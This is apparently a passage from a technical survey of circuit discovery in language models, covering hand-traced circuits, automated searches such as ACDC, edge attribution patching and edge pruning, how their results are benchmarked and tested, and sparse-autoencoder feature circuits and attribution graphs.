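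| Replacement for the other heads | Heads kept | Margin, rare words | Margin, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (intact model) | all | about 1.13 | 0.55 |
| average over ordinary text | 67 named | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| average over ordinary text | 67 random | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| average over ordinary text | none | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| output on another prompt with the same labels | 79 named | 0.67 | 0.27 |
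| output on another prompt with the same labels | about 79 random | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| output on another prompt with the same labels | none | 0.19 | −0.14 |

Replacing the outputs of a thousand heads with their averages over ordinary text gives the late layers a vector unlike any they normally receive, because those averages are so far from the heads' usual outputs on these prompts. When the replacements come from similar prompts, the named heads perform clearly better than random ones. By then, Gao and Gao had tested heads one by one and added twelve, bringing the set to 79. They report that it keeps about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, though the figures for placeholders work out to 49%.

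Choosing "similar" prompts also requires care. Gao and Gao's files store each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and a first version of their test took replacements from the next prompt in the file. For placeholder labels, this was the same list of sentences with another pair of made-up labels, so the replaced heads still carried the right pattern. The 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but after the correction they fell 0.28 nats short of it. Gao and Gao found and reported the error themselves, but a similar mistake would be easy to miss in a paper that gives only the final score.

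Using meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food" added 110 more heads to the set. The resulting 189 heads, 16% of those in Qwen3-4B, outscored the intact model.

Gao and Gao present these as *populations* of heads with a shared job, not as minimal sets, and test each population against random heads from the same layers. They do this partly because no single reader is necessary, and partly because each head has only a small direct effect on the answer. No head in Qwen3-4B adds more than 0.2 nats directly, so if direct contributions produce a margin of 1.3 nats, at least seven heads must take part ($1.3/0.2 = 6.5$). When they changed the class of the new sentence, it took 14 heads to account for half of the change in the answer, and 46 for 80%.

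This argument rules out a single responsible head, but seven is far fewer than ninety. Gao and Gao tested whether a few amplified readers could replace the rest, as they could if strength were the only issue. With rare-word labels, removing 17 of 20 readers worsened performance by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of that. The other readers must carry information that these three lack. Gao and Gao do not explain why training spread it out.

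The argument also doesn't show that no minimal sufficient set exists. Greedily deleting members from any sufficient set, for as long as it stays sufficient, would produce one that is at least locally minimal. A better reason not to report a minimal set is that there may be many with little in common, as Tsui and colleagues found in a smaller Qwen model. Gao and Gao also didn't run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which can count a head as necessary once others are removed, so their reader heads might pass it.

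### How far a case study reaches

In both studies, the people who chose the components also designed the tests. Wang and colleagues selected heads by their effect on one family of sentences and scored the circuit on the same family. Gao and Gao confirmed most of their groups of heads on new prompts. This guards against heads that look important by chance, but the new prompts come from the same templates and word lists.

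Predicting a model's behavior on new inputs is a stronger test of a circuit. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting the same sentences about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that their analysis doesn't fully explain what the heads do on these sentences.

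Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how much attention each reader gives to matching labels. The formula predicted attention fairly well on prompts with fewer examples per class but failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the typical error was about twice the limit they had set in advance.

A circuit found in one model may not apply to another. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them didn't attend to either name. Gao and Gao found the same overall method in all three of their models, with different heads in each role. Copying the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the opposite answer transferred about 60% of the difference between the two prompts in Qwen3-4B, all of it in SmolLM3-3B and about half in Llama-3.2-3B.

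GPT-2 small's performance on the indirect-object task can depend on a single word. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran the model on 300 of the task's sentences, using eight objects. It failed on 93.3% of the sentences where the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects. They counted a failure whenever the model's first word wasn't the right name. For instance, after "John gave the keys to", the model may continue with "the", as in "the keys to the car". Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so their 99.3% doesn't contradict this result. The 26-head circuit explains how the model chooses between Mary and John, but not why it produces a name rather than another word.

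## Automated circuit search and tests of what it finds

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, even for one narrow behaviour in a small model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a way to measure it. Second, they decide which parts of the model to treat as units. Third, they patch activations repeatedly to remove the units that the behaviour doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues automate only the third step, so people still have to work out what the remaining units do.

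Most automated methods search over connections, also called *edges*, instead of whole components. Because the residual stream is a sum, a connection $j \to i$ is the term that $j$ adds to the input of $i$. Removing the connection replaces that term only for $i$; all other components still receive the original output of $j$. The replacement usually comes from a *corrupted prompt*, a copy of the original with a crucial detail changed, such as a name. The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, counting three separate inputs for each attention head, and CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million.

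### Removing connections one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), by Conmy and colleagues, is a greedy deletion method. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the current circuit, and $\text{KL}(G \| H)$ the KL divergence between their output probabilities, averaged over the prompts.

1. Start with $H = G$ and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each component $v$, try removing the connection from an earlier component $w$. Call the result $H'$.
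3. If $\text{KL}(G \| H') - \text{KL}(G \| H) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold, make the removal permanent. Otherwise, restore the connection.
4. Stop after trying every connection once.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the *greater-than* task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the hand-traced circuit.

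The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. When *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC on Pythia-160M with a threshold of 0.00063, thousands of removals, each with a small effect, added up to a KL divergence of 0.28 between the circuit and the model, over 400 times the threshold.

ACDC is also slow, because it runs the model on all the prompts for every connection. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) needed over five hours to run ACDC on GPT-2 small with 200 prompts, and over eleven with 400.

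### Estimating all the effects at once

*Edge attribution patching* estimates the effect of each removal instead of measuring it. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced the method, which gives the connection from $u$ to $v$ the score

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is how fast the loss $L$ changes as the input to $v$ changes. Multiplying this gradient by the difference $z'_u - z_u$ gives a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if $v$ received $z'_u$ instead of $z_u$.

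Two forward passes through the model give all the outputs and one backward pass gives all the gradients, however many connections there are. The circuit consists of the connections with the highest scores. On average over the tasks that Syed and colleagues tried, these connections matched the known circuits better than those found by earlier methods, including ACDC.

The estimate fails when the loss is flat near the original prompt. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1 - a)$, where the activation $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing the activation raises the loss from 0 to 1. But the gradient at $a = 3$ is 0, so the connection gets a score of 0.

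*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) addresses this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the original and corrupted prompts, a technique called *integrated gradients*. In the example, with five evenly spaced values of $a$ between 0 and 3, the gradient is −1 at the lowest two (0.3 and 0.9) and 0 at the other three (1.5, 2.1 and 2.7), so its average is −0.4. Multiplying by the change in activation, −3, gives 1.2, close to the true effect of 1. The paper also uses five steps.

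Blending also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. When nothing has changed, the divergence between the patched and original outputs is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every connection. The gradient is usually nonzero at the blended prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes the further advantage that researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too.

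Even with perfect estimates, both versions score each connection as if all the others stayed in place. They can therefore miss connections that matter only in combination, such as the two inputs to an OR gate.

### Learning which connections to keep

A third approach adjusts all the connections together. Bhaskar and colleagues state the goal of their method, *edge pruning*, as an optimisation problem:

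$$\min_C \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_G(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq c$$

Here $p_G$ and $p_C$ are the output probabilities of the model and the circuit, $x$ is a prompt, and $\tilde{x}$ is its corrupted copy. The constraint requires the circuit to leave out at least a fraction $c$ of the model's connections.

There are far too many possible circuits to try, so the method gives every connection a *mask*, a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and computes the output of component $i$ as

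$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big]\Big)$$

where the sum runs over earlier components and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of $j$ on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the connection and a mask of 0 removes it. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent changes the masks to reduce

$$\text{KL} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Here, $s$ is the share of connections currently removed, and $t$ is its target, which rises during training. Training also adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, raising the penalty while $s$ is below $t$.

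The method rounds every mask to 0 or 1 at the end. A mask of 0.5 passes on a blend of two activations that no finished circuit could produce, so the method draws each mask from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each whole component, because training with connection masks alone made it hard to remove enough connections.

The three methods were compared on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with 30 sentence templates. Each method kept 3.4% of the connections. Lower KL divergence is better.

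| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Seconds | KL, 100,000 prompts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | too slow to run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues give a KL divergence of 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random. The methods differed less on a version of the task with a single template, where considering each connection separately may be good enough. Edge pruning also found the exact circuits in two tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known.

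"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(not False) and True". One search used prompts with instructions, and another used prompts with three worked examples.

| Connections kept | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| all 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| 1,041, found with instructions | 79.3% | 74.5% |
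| 1,464, found with examples | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| 653 shared by both circuits | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit's accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's on its own kind of prompt, using less than 0.04% of the connections. However, accuracy overstates how closely they match. The 1,041-connection circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the prompts with instructions, so it must have made some errors the model didn't and made up for them by correctly answering some prompts the model got wrong. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit with hundreds of connections is still hard to interpret.

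Masks can also be learned for individual activations instead of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains such a mask to minimise a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of activations kept. At every level of loss tested, this method found much smaller circuits than ranking the activations by gradient.

### Comparing search methods

Which of two methods scores better can depend on the circuit size at which they are compared. Suppose method A has a recovery score of 0.6 with 0.1% of the connections and 0.8 with 5%, while method B scores 0.2 and 1.0 at the same sizes. To avoid choosing a single size, the circuit track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues measures recovery at ten sizes and scores the entire curve.

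The track covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. The first two tasks are well studied. Mueller and colleagues chose the others partly because methods couldn't already be tuned to tasks that were not well studied. Final scores come from a private test set.

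The table shows the area between the recovery curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. All the circuits were tested with replacement activations from matched prompts.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact effect of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
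| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Learned masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run |

Integrated gradients with blended inputs did best on average. Blending the activations at each layer was competitive but took more computation. The learned masks, which use a method by Li and Janson, needed too much memory for the larger models. Rankings of whole components did worse, probably because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections.

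Measuring each connection's effect exactly worked best for GPT-2 small but poorly for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few prompts, because the method is slow, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task. The exact method identified this circuit's connections with an AUC of 0.28, compared with 0.81 for integrated gradients with blended activations.

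The scores depend little on how well very small circuits perform. If a method recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections and everything with 2% or more, its curve would miss an area of only about 0.014, and its score would be among the best in the table. The CodeLlama circuits are smaller than the smallest size on the curve, 0.1%. A method that recovers nothing with half the connections still scores 0.75, because the curve has to reach 1 when the method keeps every connection.

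Other comparisons are less favourable to gradient methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested several Pythia models on copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits found with integrated gradients reached 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size reached 79% to 99%. Choosing connections separately can leave a circuit in disconnected pieces, so that no information gets from the prompt to the output.

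The measures also differ. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference, so a circuit can do well while giving a third word the highest score. This output would count as an error in the copying task and raise the KL divergence in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

A good recovery score doesn't show how a circuit compares with chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests:

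- *Equivalence* tests whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other. The test allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- *Independence* tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should have no statistical relationship with the full model's score.
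- *Minimality* tests whether every connection in the circuit matters. The test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections and records the change in score. Repeating this shows how much change to expect from a useless connection. Each original connection should matter more than at least 90% of these.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models.

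| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of x's in a list | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a list | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase (induction) | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
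| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

None of the four circuits from trained models preserved the behaviour by this standard. But the equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher, not on the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 3.99 on every prompt where the model scores 4 would therefore fail, while one that scores 0 on half the prompts and 8 on the other half would pass. A circuit can also pass because the test had too little data to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens for the equivalence and independence tests.

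The minimality failures are easier to interpret. About half the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed with little change in faithfulness. The Python circuit passed the minimality test, although a few of its connections were also dispensable. The random connections used for comparison had almost no effect in that small model, so even a tiny effect was enough to pass.

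More lenient tests compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because if a behaviour needs 50 particular connections, a random circuit that includes each with probability 0.9 will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Still, the result shows that the published circuits are far better than arbitrary selections.

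Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. For the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, however, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model when the removed connections' values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation. Replacing everything makes the model process the corrupted prompt normally, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts, which may disrupt later layers. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

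### How the ablation changes the result

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace a component's whole output, single connections or entire paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to treat token positions separately;
- whether to corrupt a normal run or restore activations in a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

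They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

Ablation details strongly affect the score of the indirect-object circuit, which had recovered 87% of the logit difference in the original test. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads at particular positions, but their test kept or replaced whole heads. When Miller and colleagues kept only the described connections, the median score rose well above 100%. Replacing activations with those from a single corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The score also depended on which name came first in the sentence and on how many prompts went into the averages.

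Restoring a circuit's activations in a corrupted run is a different test from corrupting everything outside the circuit, because the restored outputs also reach components outside it. Those components can pass the information on, so the final answer may depend on them too.

In one of the Tracr models, even the correct circuit depends on the ablation. The model calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are "x", and a connection from the input to an attention head gives the head each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt of a given length, so replacing this connection's value with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information, so the connection must be kept. Conmy and colleagues had counted it as part of the correct circuit but searched with activations from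 other prompts, and their methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested found it perfectly.

The replacement value also affects how important each component looks. Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The fitted constant does the least damage of any replacement that carries no information about the prompt. For the median component, it did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as activations from random prompts, and 33% as much as average activations. So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the apparent importance under the other three methods came from the replacement rather than the missing information.

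A search that keeps every component whose removal does more than a fixed amount of damage will keep too many components if the replacement itself does damage. Li and Janson report that replacing components with fitted constants led to smaller circuits with lower loss. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fitted constants did no better than averages. But that benchmark tested every circuit with replacements from matched prompts, which favours searches that use the same replacements. It also fitted the constants before the search, whereas Li and Janson's method learns them together with the mask.

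### Minimal in heads or minimal in connections

A circuit can be minimal when the units are heads but not when they are connections. Suppose head $A$ sends a necessary signal to head $B$, $B$ sends the answer to the output, and a direct connection from $A$ to the output contributes nothing. Removing either head destroys the answer, so the set $\{A, B\}$ is minimal in heads, but the direct connection from $A$ to the output can be removed without changing the answer.

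The reverse is also possible, if a component's effects cancel. Suppose the output is

$$a + n - n$$

where head $A$ supplies the correct answer, $a$. Head $N$ sends $n$ to the output directly, and also to head $Q$, which passes on $-n$. Cutting any single connection in these two routes leaves an unwanted $n$ or $-n$, so no connection can be removed alone. But removing the whole of $N$ removes both terms and leaves $a$. The circuit is locally minimal in connections, although not in heads. Deleting heads one at a time would find the smaller circuit, while deleting connections one at a time would not.

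A circuit's size can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in components or connections. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head has 409 outgoing connections: three to each of the 132 heads in later layers, one to each of the 12 MLPs and one to the output. A last-layer head has only two, to the last MLP and the output. A circuit of three heads could therefore count as 6 connections or 1,227, depending on their layers. A circuit with one outgoing connection from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include all of the model's components but less than 0.5% of its connections.

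Searching for connections but testing components can raise a circuit's measured accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared two tests of the same circuits. The first kept only the selected connections. The second, which the paper describes as common practice, kept all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one was selected. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test because it restored many connections that the search had removed.

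### Repeating the search

If a search finds *the* circuit for a task, running it again on similar prompts should give much the same result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by running ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models, using a copying task. The words to be copied were rare in some runs and common in others, and each condition had three runs with fresh prompts. The paper measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

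Two runs with words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest, Pythia-1.4B. At 0.39, two circuits of equal size share about 56% of their connections. Random circuits of the size found in Pythia-1.4B would have an overlap of about 0.01, so the search results are far from random. Changing the frequency of the words lowered the overlap by only another 0.01 to 0.03.

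The circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable. Connections that appeared for only one frequency range provided 81% to 97% of their benefit on the others. Those connections were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three runs. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

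As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same analysis detected this difference, so it would probably also have detected separate mechanisms for rare and common words, at least if they used different connections. It would have missed mechanisms that differ only in token positions or in directions inside a component.

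Gradient methods have the same instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when measured exactly, though exact measurement was feasible only for GPT-2 small on two tasks. Searches average these values over a limited set of prompts and then apply a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.0100, a search keeps a connection averaging 0.0101 and drops one averaging 0.0099, but changing a few prompts can reverse the result. The paper adds that treating all connections equally may hide a stable core among weak connections that vary between searches.

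Circuits vary partly because of how the prompts are worded. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and it recommends searching for circuits separately for each template. It also introduces CEAP, a variant of integrated gradients. The circuits CEAP found overlapped more between random samples of 1,000 prompts and were similarly faithful.

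Agreement is harder to find when the analysis changes as well as the prompts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices such as the ablation, the metric, the size threshold and the unit of analysis. The resulting circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. But their behaviour was essentially uncorrelated, unlike that of the interchangeable Pythia circuits. The difference may be because a new ablation or metric changes what the circuit has to do, while new prompts of the same kind do not. The study covers only one model and one task.

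Combining many searches gives more stable results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping the connections found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Anani and colleagues use a method that combines 1,000 searches on random parts of the data. They repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds for 100 kinds of image, and the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.973. The seeds changed only which examples the procedure deleted, so this result doesn't show how much the circuits would change with a newly collected dataset.

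Unstable circuits can still be useful if the goal doesn't depend on the exact connections. *CircuitSteer* (2026) searched for circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B on two tasks, using two samples of examples for each. The connections found with the two samples overlapped by 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on the other. The method then uses directions computed from the circuits to change the model's behaviour. These directions were nearly the same for both samples, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means identical).

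### Making circuit sizes comparable

The circuits that these searches found range from 0.03% of a model's connections to about 31%, the average for ACDC on the smallest Pythia model. A few examples show why such figures don't form a ranking:

| Search and task | Model | Connections kept | Share | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, greater-than | GPT-2 small | 68 | 0.2% | all in the hand-traced circuit |
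| Edge pruning, indirect object | GPT-2 small | about 1,100 | 3.4% | KL divergence of 0.25 |
| ACDC, copying | Pythia-1.4B | about 2,300 | 2.8% | at least 80% of the model's accuracy |
| Edge pruning, logic with instructions | CodeLlama-13B | 1,041 | 0.03% | accuracy of 79% instead of 82% |

Reporting a circuit's size as a percentage of the model's connections makes circuits in large models look smaller. A model with ten times as many components has about a hundred times as many connections, so a circuit with the same number of connections makes up about a hundredth of the percentage it would in the smaller model. The CodeLlama circuit has the smallest percentage in the table but 15 times as many connections as the greater-than circuit. Reporting both the circuit's number of connections and the model's total avoids this problem.

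The total number of connections depends on how researchers draw the graph. Giving each attention head one input instead of three removes almost two thirds of the connections in GPT-2 small without changing the model. Counting heads separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues did, increases the total. The sizes of two circuits are comparable only if both are measured on the same graph and the test keeps exactly the parts included in each circuit's size.

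The circuits also have to pass the same test, with the same kind of prompts, replacement values, metric and tolerance. Relaxing the tolerance alone can shrink a circuit considerably. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down a scale of eleven values changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three. Plotting size against recovery for both methods, on prompts that neither search used, lets readers compare them at equal recovery. Repeating each search shows whether the two methods' circuits differ in size by more than two runs of the same method do.

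## Keeping only a few learned sparse features

Even a small circuit of heads or connections can be hard to understand, so researchers also build circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping that people can interpret a small set of these features directly. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs build on decades of work in sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers had scaled them to models with billions of parameters.

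### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer with 768 dimensions has only 768 perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably keeps track of far more than 768 concepts. The *superposition* hypothesis is that models store concepts along overlapping directions, which works tolerably well as long as few concepts are present at the same time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

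$$x = Wf$$

where $f$ lists the strengths of $n$ concepts, $W$ has one column for each concept's direction, and the activation $x$ has fewer than $n$ entries.

An SAE tries to recover $f$ from $x$. In the common TopK design, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score. The sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then adds up the directions of the remaining features, weighted by their scores. The difference between the original activation and this sum is the *reconstruction error* $\varepsilon$, which training reduces. Other designs replace TopK with a ReLU and a penalty on the total activation. For GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, Delisle and Tan used 3,072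 features and $k = 64$.

A small error doesn't show that the SAE has found the right features. Cui and colleagues give an example with three concepts in two dimensions:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second and third concepts point in opposite directions. If the strengths are $(0.5, 1.0, 0.8)$, the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. An SAE that uses $W$ as its decoder and its transpose as its encoder, with a ReLU, returns the strengths $(0.5, 0.2, 0)$. The third concept is missing, and the second appears weaker than the first even though it is the strongest of the three. But decoding these strengths gives $(0.5, 0.2)$ again, so the reconstruction error is zero.

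The same SAE makes no mistake when only one of the two opposed concepts is present. If each appears independently on 1% of tokens, both appear together on one token in 10,000, but if each appears on half of all tokens, they appear together on a quarter of them. Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE recovers every concept exactly in the limit where concepts become extremely rare, provided the dictionary is large enough and no two directions have a positive dot product. It is not yet known whether the concepts in a real language model are rare enough.

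### Few features per token or few per task

The "sparse" in "sparse autoencoder" refers to $k$, the number of features active on one token. A task can need many more features than that, or fewer. A ten-token prompt with $k = 64$ and an SAE at each of 12 layers has $64 \times 12 \times 10 = 7{,}680$ active features, if we count a feature separately at each position. The answer may depend on a hundred of them or on several thousand. Other prompts for the same task will activate other features, so even a dictionary that is very sparse on each token doesn't guarantee a small circuit. To find out how many features a task needs, we have to keep only some of them and ablate the rest.

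Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced methods for finding circuits made of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reuse the procedure and describe it in detail. It works on pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". The metric $m$ is the logit difference between the two verbs. The estimated effect of a feature $v$ is

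$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v_i}$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the two prompts and the values $v_i$ lead in equal steps from $v(x')$ to $v(x)$. This is integrated gradients again, applied to one feature at a time.

The circuit consists of the features with the largest effects. To test the circuit, the experimenter sets every other feature to its average value and computes the recovery score in the form that Mueller and colleagues later adopted for their benchmark.

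Marks and colleagues also used such circuits in a method called SHIFT, in which a person examines the features behind a classifier's decisions and ablates those that seem irrelevant to the task. This improved the classifier's performance on new kinds of data. The person must be able to judge the features, but the circuit doesn't have to be minimal.

### The reconstruction error as a node

SAE features never add up to the exact activation, so the experimenter must decide how to handle the error $\varepsilon$. By default, Marks and colleagues treat the error at each layer and token position as an extra node and include it in the circuit if its estimated effect is large enough. When the circuit includes error nodes, part of its computation runs through vectors that nobody has interpreted.

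Counting an error node as one node also makes the circuit look smaller than it is. In Llama-3.1-8B, a feature contributes one number at a given position, while an error node contributes 4,096. If an SAE were so bad that it always output the average activation, all the information would be in the errors, and a circuit with no features, only one error node per layer and position, would have a perfect recovery score. A feature circuit's score is therefore much more informative when reported alongside the score of the same circuit without its error nodes.

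Replacing the activation at a single layer with the SAE's reconstruction shows how much a model relies on the error there. When Delisle and Tan did this on ordinary text, the prediction loss rose by 0.08 nats per token in GPT-2, 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B. An increase of 0.24 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about a fifth. They trained their SAEs on only five million tokens, so larger SAEs trained on more text may do better. But a feature circuit usually spans many layers, and the losses could add up if it dropped the error at all of them.

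### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic extended this approach in 2025 with *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at one output on one prompt. Their features come from *transcoders*. An SAE reconstructs an activation vector from sparse features, whereas a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

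The graph takes four steps to build:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors, which stay fixed from here on.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs. This gives a *replacement model*. At each layer and position, add an error node for the difference between what the features produce and what the MLP produced.
3. Split the input of every feature, and of the output, into contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors. Because the attention weights and normalisation factors are fixed, these contributions simply add up. Each one is a connection in the graph.
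4. Prune the graph by removing nodes and connections with little total influence on the output.

With its error nodes, the replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features explain anything. How much the features explain depends on how much of the influence on the output comes through them rather than from error nodes. Suppose 60% of the influence on the output comes from one feature and 40% from error nodes, and the feature gets two thirds of its input from the prompt's tokens and one third from an earlier error. Then only $0.6 \times 2/3 = 40\%$ of the influence runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Anthropic's researchers use both this strict share and a more lenient one that gives partial credit when features account for some of a node's input.

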